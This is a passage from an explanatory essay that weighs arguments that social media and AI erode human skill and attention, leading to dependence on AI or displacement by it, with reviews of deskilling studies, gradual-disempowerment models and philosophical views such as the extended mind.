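# Whether cultural decline from social media and automation leads to human dependence on AI or displacement by it

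## The claim and the terms it uses

In debates about AI, "cultural degradation" means an alleged decline in a whole population's attention, skill and effortful creative work. Some writers hold that social media and automated tools have already caused such a decline and that generative AI (software, such as chatbots, that produces text, images or code on request) is making it worse. They expect a weakened humanity to become dependent on AI or be displaced by it. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) named their paper *Brainrot* after the slang word for this worry, and they argue that AI safety researchers have neglected it. Plato objected to writing on similar grounds, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, and few people now think that literacy harmed the human mind.

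### Four premises

A person can accept one part of the argument and reject the next, so it helps to number the parts.

1. Attention, skill and creative effort have declined, and social media and older automation caused a material part of the decline.
2. Using AI weakens attention, skill and creative effort further.
3. People with weaker skills rely on AI more and check it less, or else AI replaces them sooner.
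4. Nothing corrects this in time.

If all four hold, people come to depend on AI, or AI displaces them.

Premise 1 claims both a trend and a cause. Test scores could fall for reasons unrelated to phones, and phones could do harm that other changes hide. The argument can also survive in weaker form without this premise, because if AI weakens people on its own and nothing corrects that, even a population that was doing well before chatbots could become dependent on AI or be displaced by it. The argument does need Premise 4, because people often lose skills and regain them, and a loss that someone notices and repairs need not lead to dependence or displacement. Historically, the main repair has been education. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, describes how each new generation learned what a changed economy demanded, and adds that this always depended on learning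 itself staying intact. Premise 4 is most plausible if students hand their learning to AI as well.

A translator who has worked from Portuguese into English for fifteen years can illustrate the argument. Under premise 1, her skills were declining before she used a chatbot. Her phone interrupts her reading, and for years a translation memory (a program that stores past translations and suggests them for similar sentences) has saved her from rewording familiar passages. She then starts using AI to write drafts, which she corrects. Under premise 2, her own drafting gets worse from lack of practice. Under premise 3, she may rely more on the AI's drafts and miss an error such as a dropped "not", or her client may notice how little she changes and stop paying for her work. Under premise 4, nobody intervenes. The agency pays by the corrected page, so she has no time to translate by hand. The trainees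 who might have replaced her also learned on machine drafts, and the readers cannot complain about mistranslations because they do not read Portuguese.

Any part of this could fail to happen. She might use the hours she saves to work on the hardest passages and get better at them. Her client might need her more than before, because someone has to take responsibility for the contract.

### Skills lost, never learned and learned wrong

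Official job classifications, such as the one the Maldives Ministry of Finance publishes, define skill as the ability to carry out the tasks and duties of a job. Chalkidis and Søgaard mean something closer to craft, which is mastery of an activity and control over it, as in basketball, wood carving or coding. The argument about cultural decline concerns skill in this second sense. If the translator's job turns into correcting drafts, she may have every skill the job now requires while her mastery of translation fades.

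*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse. Chalkidis and Søgaard stress that it is gradual and partial, so a researcher should look for a lower score rather than a complete loss of ability. Some authors use the word more loosely. *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care* adopts a definition under which deskilling has happened as soon as clinicians get fewer chances to exercise a skill. Having fewer chances may lead to a loss of skill but is not itself a loss, so it helps to check which of the two an author has measured.

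*Never-skilling* is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work the learner would have practised on. Some medical researchers call it upskilling inhibition, and the review *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* distinguishes it from the loss of expertise doctors already have. *Mis-skilling* means learning a tool's errors as if they were correct. For example, a trainee translator who learns a mistranslated legal term from a machine draft may use it confidently for years.

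*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), which is about medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible of these failures because earlier results can be compared with new ones. Never-skilling shows no decline, since the skill never formed. Mis-skilling looks like learning, but the learner must later unlearn what they learned. Whether a given loss occurred is a separate question from whether it harms anyone.

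### Offloading, dependence and displacement

*Cognitive offloading* means using an aid such as a note, a map or a chatbot to reduce mental work. Most of it is sensible. An adult who already knows arithmetic loses little by using a calculator. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI might be different because earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose the thought, whereas a chatbot can compose it for them.

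Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, makes a distinction that is important for premise 3. A doctor can hand over part of the work, such as recalling facts or ranking possible diagnoses, and still judge the result. Or the doctor can stop judging it too, which Greengrass calls metacognitive offloading (metacognition is the monitoring of one's own thinking). The translator who lets a machine write the draft has handed over part of the work. If she also accepts without checking that the draft is faithful, errors can get through even though she has the skill to spot them.

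Researchers use *over-reliance* to mean accepting wrong advice and *under-reliance* to mean rejecting correct advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. Counting how often people agree with a machine measures neither, because agreeing is sensible when the machine is right, so the researcher also has to know which advice was wrong.

In this argument, *dependence* has to mean more than heavy use. People are dependent on a tool when doing without it, or judging its output, would be impossible or would bring more hardship than they could bear. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, uses the word more broadly, for any technology that has become part of a routine because it is useful, and does not treat such dependence as inherently a problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is closer to the stricter sense. Its scheme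 for classifying chatbot conversations does not count long, intense or wide-ranging use as dependence if the user still functions independently. In the stricter sense, a translator who could go back to working by hand next week, more slowly and for somewhat less money, is not dependent, but she would be if she could no longer do the work or would lose her flat.

*Displacement* has a narrower meaning in economics than in this argument. *Automation and New Tasks*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes a displacement effect, in which machines and software take over tasks that workers used to do. It also describes an opposing reinstatement effect, in which new tasks arise where people have the advantage. Losing tasks to a machine therefore need not mean that fewer people have work. The argument about cultural decline uses *displacement* more broadly, to mean the replacement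 of people by AI in work, culture or decisions. A single decision can lead to both displacement and dependence. If a client who reads no Portuguese replaces a translator with AI, the translator is displaced and the client now depends on the AI.

### Assisted and unassisted performance

*Assisted performance* is how well the person and the tool do a task together. *Unassisted performance* is how well the person does it without the tool. Suppose that in January an examiner gives the translator 100 passages to translate without AI and another 100 to translate with it, then repeats the test in December with new passages of equal difficulty. The table uses invented numbers to show how many she translates correctly each time.

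| | By hand | With AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 80 | 88 | 8 |
| December | 72 | 93 | 21 |

Her agency sees only her finished work, which has improved by 5 points even though her own ability has dropped by 8. The improvement may have come from a better model that the software company released over the summer.

Her 21-point gap is a tool-removal cost, a term from Trattner's (2026) *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a framework for testing people who use AI to check claims. Trattner warns that, despite the name, this cost measures what the tool contributes at that moment, not lost skill or dependence. A colleague who scored 72 by hand in January and still scores 72 in December would show the same gap, even though her skill had not declined.

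Even the 8-point fall may not be entirely the tool's doing. Say that similar translators who never had AI slid from 80 to 78 over the same year, perhaps because the agency sent everyone duller work. If the translator's scores are typical of those who did have AI, then AI accounts for 6 points of the fall. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a "skilling effect" that makes this comparison. In simplified notation, for *N* people at time *t*:

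$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Y_{it}(1,\dots,1,0) - Y_{it}(0,\dots,0,0)\,\right]$$

Here *Y* is the result person *i* would get, and the string in brackets shows whether that person had the tool (1) or not (0) on each occasion up to *t*. The left-hand term describes people who had the tool every time until now and have just lost it, and the right-hand term describes the same people if they had never had it. No one can be observed under both conditions, so researchers estimate the difference by comparing similar groups. In the example, the difference is 72 − 78 = −6.

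Wang and Baiocchi take a negative skilling effect to suggest deskilling, but a beginner can have a negative effect without losing any skill. Suppose a trainee's score rises from 40 to 55 with AI, when practice by hand would have raised it to 65. Her skilling effect is −10 even though she has improved, which makes hers a case of partial never-skilling. To distinguish it from the experienced translator's case, a researcher needs a score from before the tool arrived.

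### What each kind of study can show

In a *randomised trial*, researchers decide by lottery who gets AI and who does not. If the groups are large enough, they start out much alike, so a later difference in average scores can be attributed to having AI. This reasoning applies only to what the lottery decided. Fan separates trials that randomise how the tool behaves (full answers for one group, hints for another) from trials that randomise access and then observe how people use it. If trainees in a trial of access who asked for hints became better translators than those who asked for finished drafts, hints may teach more, or the keener trainees may have chosen hints.

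The result also depends on what the comparison group did. Trainees who practise with AI might do better than trainees who did nothing but worse than trainees who practised by hand, so Trattner wants researchers to report both comparisons. Timing is another weak point in studying lasting loss. Trattner suggests a final test after, for example, 7 to 14 days, and adds that a test after one week does not establish effects over months.

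A *before-and-after comparison* measures people's performance before and after a tool is introduced. This is often the best method available, because a hospital or firm gives the tool to everyone at once. But other events in the meantime can affect performance, and people change over time even without the tool. *Integrative systematic review of psychodrama psychotherapy research*, from a field that often has to work without control groups, gives the standard names for these two problems, history and maturation. A drop in unassisted scores is therefore a reason to suspect the tool, but it doesn't establish that the tool caused the drop. Evidence for premise 1 consists largely of before-and-after comparisons on a national scale, because researchers can't assign half a country to live without smartphones.

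The label on a study can mislead. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a much-discussed colonoscopy study as randomly assigning procedures to be done with or without AI, while Trattner classes the same study as observational. The comparison relevant to skill is between doctors' unaided work before AI arrived and their unaided work afterwards, and procedures were not randomly assigned to those two periods.

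In a *correlational survey*, researchers question or test many people once and check whether heavier users of AI score lower on something. Surveys cover ordinary people in ordinary use, which trials rarely do. But a correlation can't show whether AI weakened the heavy users, as premise 2 claims, or people who were already weaker use AI more, as premise 3 claims. When people rate their own thinking, their answers can show that they feel they are making less effort, but not that they have lost an ability. AI companies keep even larger records, covering millions of conversations. Fan points out that these records show which tasks people hand over and what the AI returns, but not whether the person could have done the task alone.

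Studies that give people a tool and then withdraw it fit premise 2 most closely. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI, and varied what they had to give up to get help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) randomly assigned people either to have AI for the first 12 problems and then continue without it, or to a control group that never had it. Such designs measure unassisted performance directly, but a drop in the minutes after withdrawal is hard to interpret. People don't forget fractions in one sitting, and a broken rhythm or annoyance at losing the help could also cause the drop.

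That trial may also have a smaller flaw. The experimenters excluded people who could not solve basic fraction problems, but participants with AI could pass by submitting its answers. The AI group may therefore have kept some people who would have been excluded from the control group.

Trials that randomise each task instead of each person have another problem. If the agency decided at random which texts the translator did with AI, the tool would already have changed her habits when she worked by hand, so that work would be a poor substitute for the work of a translator who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and, at staggered dates, some gain it and others lose it. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt at all with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

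To show that a loss lasts, researchers would have to withdraw the tool, wait, let people practise again and measure how much they recover. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) sketches a similar study. It would follow working teams over time, plant errors in their material to see who still catches them, and use a separate lottery to give some of them extra training to replace the practice they have lost. Evidence about recovery would bear on premise 4 as well as premise 2. If a month of working by hand brings the translator back to 80, her loss is curable, and the remaining question is whether anyone will pay for that month.

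## Who makes the argument and where they disagree

Writers on technology, culture and AI risk have each made part of the four-premise argument. They disagree most about whether human decline helps AI take over human roles or results from it. A study showing that people lose skills when they use AI would therefore support some versions of the argument but have little bearing on others.

### Decline before chatbots

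In *Humane* (2019), a talk to the technology industry, Tristan Harris used the phrase "human downgrading" for the loss of attention, free choice and shared beliefs that he blamed on social media. Harris, who had been a design ethicist at Google, thought that machines could do harm by exploiting human weaknesses long before they overtook human strengths such as intelligence, which was when people expected trouble. Software far less intelligent than a viewer can keep him watching until two in the morning if it predicts which video he will click on next. Harris said that recommendations accounted for 70% of the billion hours people spent on YouTube each day.

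Harris therefore asserts premise 1. He also supports premise 4 by arguing that problems such as climate change require more agreement and critical thought, while people are becoming less capable of both. He believed the industry could reverse this by changing what it rewards, but that companies could not do it one at a time. He told Axios in *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* that a company that reforms before its rivals will lose to them.

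His figures show that the platforms are very good at holding attention, but not that people can no longer concentrate when they want to. For example, he cites a finding that people focus on a computer screen for about 40 seconds at a time, which could be a habit they would drop in a quiet room with a good book.

The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, in *An Age of Extinction is Coming, Here's How to Survive* (2025), describes a decline in three steps. The first is substitution, in which a digital version replaces something physical, as dating apps replace meeting in bars and churches. The second is distraction. Douthat thinks many of the substitutes are worse than the originals but replace them anyway because they are more addictive, easier to reach and seemingly less risky. The third is obsolescence, when ordinary life starts to seem pointless next to what is on the screen. Along the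 way, parents only weakly pass on skills such as holding a long conversation or reading a book, which is a form of never-skilling. Douthat says that all this was under way before AI and that AI will intensify every part of it.

Douthat doesn't think premise 4 applies to everyone. He expects families, religions and art forms to survive among people who deliberately work to preserve them, so he predicts widespread cultural loss more than universal dependence on AI.

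Douthat also attributes a lot to one cause, though birth rates in Japan and Italy fell below replacement level in the 1970s, long before the smartphone. His claim that the substitutes are inferior needs support too, since someone who chooses short videos over novels may simply like them more. He answers that people get less out of the substitutes but return to them anyway. That is plausible for some products, but it requires evidence for each one, and a newspaper column can't supply much of it.

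### Decline as a result of handing over work

Other writers start with a healthy population and describe how AI could weaken it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists "human enfeeblement" as a type of risk, in which people become physically or mentally weaker because AI assists or interferes with them. It warns that people and institutions with poorer judgement might mismanage the dangerous technologies they inherit.

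Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, explain how people could become dependent on AI. Companies that replace workers with AI undercut those that do not, so competition pushes all of them to automate. People also give up tasks for convenience. The world then becomes faster and more complicated, and people can only cope in practice by relying on AI even more. With machines doing nearly all the work, people have little reason to learn anything difficult. Eventually they no longer understand how their civilisation works and cannot regain control of it.

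Unlike premise 3, where weak skills lead to reliance or replacement, this argument has AI replacing capable people first. Their skills fade afterwards, which makes the replacement hard to undo. The argument does not require social media, although Hendrycks and colleagues mention elsewhere that competition between platforms favours the most addictive formats.

The argument's step about incentives is doubtful. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and millions of people still study chess. But fewer people would learn to run a power grid for fun, and a society would miss that kind of knowledge.

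Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people would lose something vital even if AI looked after them perfectly. His argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People have free will and autonomy, and no reward can make up for losing their autonomy.
2. AI is improving exponentially and will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until deciding for oneself becomes illogical because it leads to worse results.
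4. Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to prefer them and will resist human decision-making.

Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the life of someone it considers unable to manage. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021. Her father was in charge of her life, though she still had her skills and went on touring and performing demanding routines. In Krook's account, deskilling comes later, when people who have stopped making decisions get worse at making them.

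The main objection Krook considers is that some rewards compensate for some loss of autonomy. His example is self-driving cars. He cites a comparison in which Waymo's driverless cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, and many people would give up driving for that. Krook replies by imagining a car so cautious that it won't drive its owner to a friend's birthday party on a rainy night. He also argues that comfort does not make up for living under someone else's control, and points to slave owners who defended slavery by calling slaves happy.

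The comparison with slavery works only if people cannot take back the power to make their own decisions. A passenger who could drive herself instead has delegated a task and is still free. So the argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption, which Krook supports less than the others. He suggests that regaining lost skills could take a long time, citing the thirteen years Spears needed to end her conservatorship. But that is how long a legal order lasted, so it doesn't show how long people take to relearn a skill.

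### Losing influence with skills intact

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover by AI. They use "alignment" to mean how far a system gives people what they want, and they apply the word to economies, cultures and states as well as to AI. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states are "fairly aligned" today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
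2. Two things maintain this alignment. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought in order to run.
3. If AI supplies the labour and thought, the systems stop needing people, and deliberate steering becomes weaker too.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
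5. The systems influence one another, so a problem in one spreads. A rich company can lobby for laws that make it richer.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The second step is the least familiar. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a practical reason to educate them and keep them healthy. It also needs police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Political scientists call a country funded mainly by income such as oil revenue a "rentier state", and its government has less need to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues worry that taxes on AI profits would have the same effect as oil revenue.

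Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about the economy. Wages have made up around 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers can buy things mostly because they are paid to work. If wages disappeared, the state could give people money instead, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. On culture, they borrow from theories of cultural evolution the idea that a harmful belief can spread only so far before it ruins the people who hold it. That limit would weaken if AI could carry the belief instead.

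Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on people losing skills. Suppose the Portuguese translator and all her colleagues translate as well as they ever did, but AI does the same work for a hundredth of the price. The agency lets them go, they pay less tax, and the government has one less reason to care what they want. This could happen even if premises 1, 2 and 3 were all false. A trial showing that doctors keep their skills after years of using AI would therefore not be evidence against their argument.

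Kulveit and colleagues treat declining skills only as a side effect that speeds up automation. In what they call "anticipatory disinvestment", people who expect AI to take over a task stop training for it, and the shortage of trained people makes automation more attractive. People may also lose influence while keeping their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* describes teams of people and AI that outcompete people working alone, even though the teams' output reflects human values less faithfully.

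Much depends on whether institutions treat people well because they need them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one despite enormous oil revenues, which suggests that healthy institutions can keep treating people well after losing one reason to do so. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its citizens to work, fight and run its ministries, and that AI might remove all of these needs at once. No country has been in that position, so history can't settle the matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI will keep improving without interruption, and both Kulveit and colleagues' argument and Krook's make that assumption.

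### Which came first

If a country's institutions can be in better or worse shape when AI arrives, it matters when their decline began. Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* that decline results from delegating decisions to AI. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) In his account, information systems that reward outrage lead governments to rush from one visible crisis to the next, and careful human deliberation comes to seem slow and expensive. Governments then hand decisions to AI and, through lack of practice, lose the ability to make such decisions themselves. Eventually they can no longer challenge what the AI recommends, and the arrangement becomes permanent.

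Some critics object that Sahoo's model and the one by Kulveit and colleagues both start from a healthy society. They argue that the public's ability to think and its institutions' ability to respond had already declined, and that a weakened public hands decisions to AI sooner and resists less. Harris and Douthat also believe the decline came first, although neither wrote in response to these models.

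The criticism partly misreads both papers. In a footnote, Kulveit and colleagues say they do not mean that today's systems are just or satisfy people completely. Their argument requires only that there is some alignment that AI could destroy. Sahoo goes further and says that institutions that begin with high capacity can limit delegation, while those that begin with low capacity slide into delegating everything.

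Sahoo's equation helps to show what is really in dispute. In slightly simplified notation:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

*C* is capacity, meaning an institution's ability to challenge and change AI recommendations. *D* is the share of decisions it makes without human deliberation, and *U* is 1 in a year when its capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegates half its decisions and uses its capacity on the rest loses 4% of that capacity each year. If it starts at 100, it falls below 50 after 17 years. If an earlier decline had reduced it to 70, it falls below 50 after 9 years. (The starting points and the threshold of 50 are invented.) In this example, the earlier decline makes the institution cross the threshold sooner but does not change where it ends up.

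That is because the equation has no term for recovery. Each year it multiplies capacity by a number no greater than 1, so capacity can never rise, and any steady delegation eventually reduces it to nothing. Sahoo reports that institutions cross the point of no return after 15 to 20 years with his main settings, and after 8 to 50 years with others. He finds it reassuring that the endpoint stays the same. But varying the speed of a decline cannot show whether the decline would stop, and the equation assumes premise 4 instead of testing it.

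Now suppose the institution can retrain staff and regains 8% of its lost capacity each year. If it delegates half its decisions, it settles at about 67, whether it started at 100 or at 70. An institution that delegates everything and leaves its staff idle settles at 32. If weak institutions delegate much more than strong ones, as Sahoo assumes, an early decline could lead an institution to settle at 32 instead of 67. Whether the critics are right depends on how quickly lost capacity comes back and how much more a weakened institution delegates, and nobody has measured either well.

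Capacity in this model also differs from personal skill. Sahoo gives the example of an economist who can forecast risks to the whole financial system but leaves her agency because emergencies keep interrupting her. The agency loses capacity even though her skill hasn't changed. Studies of deskilling in individuals can therefore support the model only indirectly.

His historical evidence is a study of the US federal budget. He calculates that spending on prevention and long-term planning, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. He describes this as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of all federal spending, which cannot be right, since the government spent more than $2.5 trillion in 2007. The percentages are probably shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. Even if the dollar figures are correct, they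 measure spending rather than ability, and almost all of the period came before governments could delegate much to AI. If they show a decline in capacity, that decline began without AI, which fits the critics' order of events better than Sahoo's.

The critics' own evidence has a different weakness. Much of what they describe in American schools, news media and government is institutions serving the wrong goals. A government that listened more to the wealthy than to ordinary voters in the 1980s and 1990s was failing those voters, but that doesn't mean they were thinking less clearly. Nor does it show a decline unless earlier governments listened better. Falling literacy scores are more direct evidence about ability, but the critics would still have to link those scores to how readily people hand over decisions.

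The two orders are compatible, since people could have been declining already and then decline faster once they delegate. Scores from before AI arrived would help to separate the two effects. But even if people with low scores turned out to delegate more, they might be doing so sensibly, because AI helps them more, just as a spellchecker helps poor spellers more.

The order also matters for policy. Sahoo wants constitutions to protect budgets for prevention and to require human deliberation on major decisions. These measures might preserve a capacity that still exists. If it is already gone, somebody has to rebuild it, and a government without it may be unable to pass the reforms.

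### Whether a decline could hide itself

The critics also suggest that if few people have noticed the decline, the failure to notice may itself be a symptom. "Memetic capture" is the related idea that a culture can drift away from what is good for people without its members being able to tell.

In its strongest form, this makes the claim almost impossible to refute, because it treats both reports of decline and the absence of reports as confirmation. Silence would be evidence of decline only if healthy societies worried about decline more often than declining societies do. Nobody has shown that they do, though they might because they are more alert. A society with nothing wrong with it would also be fairly quiet.

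People have discussed the issue publicly. Harris was warning about falling human capacity in 2019, and the critics themselves rely on test scores that someone chose to collect and publish.

A decline might weaken the institutions that would otherwise detect it. This more modest version of the suggestion is reasonable and can be tested. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* recommends tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills so that a widespread decline would be noticed. Such tests can detect a decline that people don't notice in themselves, because someone who reads badly will do badly on a reading test whether or not he knows it. Examiners might lower their standards over the years, but they can check for that by reusing old questions.

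People can also notice a problem without acting on it. When the United States replaced its main federal school law in 2015, it loosened the penalties for schools with poor results but kept annual testing. If American pupils then did worse, officials could see the decline in their scores. That would be a failure to respond, which is the subject of premise 4, and it can happen even when people are still able to see the problem.

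### How much AI safety research covers deskilling

The critics also ask why so few people in AI safety have taken up their concern. To measure how much attention the field gives to deskilling and addiction, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers from 2022 to 2025 at the leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and the main language-technology conferences. Among roughly 18,000 papers in 2025, they found more than 2,000 that concerned AI safety in some form and 10 on cognitive and mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

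They also searched the technical documents that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had published about their models. The developers had written about toxic content and discrimination from the start, and more recently about cyberattacks and weapons, but much less about deskilling and addiction.

A keyword search can miss many relevant papers. For deskilling, the keywords were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so a paper about students who learn less with a chatbot would count only if its title or abstract used one of them. Chalkidis and Søgaard checked by hand whether the keywords in the developers' documents had the relevant meaning, but they did not do this for the conference papers because there were too many. They present the counts as a guide to general trends. The choice of conferences also matters because much of the research on deskilling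 appears elsewhere, including some of the studies they cite, which come from a medical journal and a conference on human–computer interaction.

The zero shows that deskilling was nearly absent from the titles and abstracts of technical AI research. The idea was in the literature by 2020, so the zero does not show that people concerned about AI risk had ignored it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, included the loss of human agency and autonomy among its risks, and its description of that risk mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

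Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the gap, though they admit that their list rests heavily on their own impressions. Laws require companies to deal with some other harms, and no company profits from telling its customers to use its product less. Deskilling is also harder to detect than a toxic sentence because it shows up only after many conversations. Academic researchers tend to follow the industry's interests. If these explanations are right, the field could have neglected deskilling even if no one's judgement had declined.

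## When losing a skill is a harm

People have lost many skills that nobody misses. Gunpowder put archers out of work and the printing press put copyists out of work. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* describes both as progress for society, though jobs and skills were lost. Most people today can't shoot a deer with a longbow or copy out a Bible by hand, and they are no worse off. So even a perfect trial showing that AI makes people lose a skill wouldn't show whether they needed it.

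### Plato's complaint and the extended mind

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth invents writing and offers it to King Thamus as a way to improve memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who trust in writing will stop practising their memory, and that pupils who read a lot without a teacher will seem wise while knowing very little. Socrates agrees. In the Perseus Digital Library's translation, he adds that writing is like a painting, whose figures look alive but cannot answer questions.

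Thamus was probably right about memory, since few people today can recite a long poem, but most would think writing well worth that loss. His point about pupils holds up better today. Socrates accepts that writing can remind someone who already knows a subject, so his worry is mostly about learners. Teachers have the same worry about pupils who get their essays from a chatbot. Socrates also complained that writing can't answer questions. A chatbot can, but that may make it even easier to feel wise.

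A well-known philosophical reply denies that the person with the tool has lost anything. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so his belief about the address is partly in the notebook. More generally, they hold that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head still counts when part of it happens outside.

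They do not say this of every tool. Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last of these is necessary.

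If they are right, a test of unassisted performance can be unfair. Asking Otto for the address after taking away his notebook would be like asking Inga after removing part of her brain. The Portuguese translator, who scored 72 by hand and 93 with AI, could say that 93 is her real score.

Many philosophers think this goes too far. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* describes a rival view, "embedded" cognition, according to which people think with the help of their surroundings but a notebook can't literally be part of a mind. *Extended Implicit Bias* discusses another objection, "cognitive bloat". If Otto's notebook can hold his beliefs, it is hard to explain why a library can't hold them too.

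Whether or not the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind, he won't find the museum without it. Clark and Chalmers answer that brains also stop working at times, such as when someone is asleep or drunk, and that a tool only has to be available in most of the situations that call for it. That answer works for one man and his notebook, but less well for a population that relies on the same few AI services, because an outage or a bad update can affect every user at once.

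Chatbots are also a poor match for Otto's notebook. Margondai and colleagues point out that language models are often confidently wrong, so nobody should accept their answers automatically. A careful user consults a chatbot as she might a colleague, and only a careless one treats it as Otto treats his notebook. Even the careless user hasn't approved its contents beforehand, as Otto did.

### Losses that are bad in themselves

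Ferdman (2025) argues in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* that people can lose skills such as basket-weaving, hunting or coding without harm, but that losing any of four core capacities always makes a life worse. These are the capacities to know and reason, to form moral and caring relationships, to create, and to exert willpower when something is difficult. Her view is a form of perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in developing human abilities and using them well. For example, a climber who reaches the top of Everest has achieved something that a passenger who arrives by helicopter has not. On this theory, even a machine that never made a mistake could harm people by doing all their thinking for them.

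Ferdman calls the problem structural because she doubts that individuals can solve it by self-discipline. People develop a capacity slowly, through practice and failure, and they learn from others how to use it and why it is worth having. Their surroundings can encourage practice, as a library encourages reading. Ferdman uses the term "capacity-hostile environment" for surroundings that offer few occasions to practice and little encouragement to look for more. A washing machine doesn't create such an environment, but automating writing, planning, navigation and entertainment all at once might, even if each change would be harmless on its own.

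Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. Someone who asks it how to spend a free hour, and later how to find a career, comes to follow plans instead of making them. He gets less practice weighing options, and when a plan fails he can blame the assistant instead of learning from the failure. She accepts that an assistant might also free him to use his abilities elsewhere, and suggests designs that would help, such as time limits, unexpected recommendations and coaching on managing without the assistant.

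Part of her account supports premise 4, that nothing corrects the decline in time. She argues that people who have learned something only at a shallow level can't appreciate mastery of it and so have little reason to pursue it, and that once enough people are in that position, the capacity may wither across a whole society. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and music seems to count against it. Once there were recordings, households no longer needed someone who could play the piano, yet people who can't play still admire those who can and pay for their own children to learn.

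Her distinction between skills and capacities is also hard to draw, because people always reason about something in particular, such as code, contracts or the tracks of a deer. If programmers do most of their hard thinking while coding, losing that skill could weaken their capacity to reason. It might not if they move on to something equally demanding. The harm depends on what they do instead, which we can't determine through philosophy.

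Ferdman builds on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who argued in 2015 that technology could cause *moral deskilling*. For Vallor, being a good person takes skills learned through practice. A soldier learns restraint by having to decide whether to shoot, and a carer learns patience by caring for someone. Autonomous weapons and care robots could take away these chances to practise. Vallor thinks the outcome is still open, and that technology could also help people develop moral skills. Ess, who also writes about virtue and technology, fears that "no-skilling" will follow deskilling, as people lose the surroundings they need to acquire virtues at all.

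*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why losing moral skills would matter in war. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy fighter who is a lawful target, yet miss a moral reason to hold fire. Having a person approve each attack helps only if that person can recognise the reason and has time to act on it. It is unclear how far moral skills have declined, since most tests of qualities such as empathy rely on what people say about themselves.

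Vallor adapted the idea from a debate about industrial work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that managers separate the planning of work from the doing of it. A skilled machinist used to decide how to cut a part. With computer-controlled machine tools, a programmer in an office could make that decision, and the machinist loaded the metal and watched. The firm could then pay him less and replace him more easily.

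Critics replied that Braverman mistook what managers wanted for what they achieved, and that he gave too little attention to workers' resistance and to new skills such as programming. In 1991, Duncan Gallie analysed British survey data and found that many more workers reported a rise in the skill their jobs required than a fall, though the gains went mostly to people who already had good jobs. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) examines the question for AI by tracking the abilities, skills and knowledge that US jobs required from 2011 to 2025. A job can come to require less ability without the person doing it losing any, so such data are more relevant to displacement than to lost ability.

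### Four questions about a lost skill

The argument about cultural decline does not need perfectionism. It needs losses that leave people unable to do without a tool or to judge what it produces. Four questions help to pick these out:

1. Does the tool fail, or might people lose access to it, when something important is at stake?
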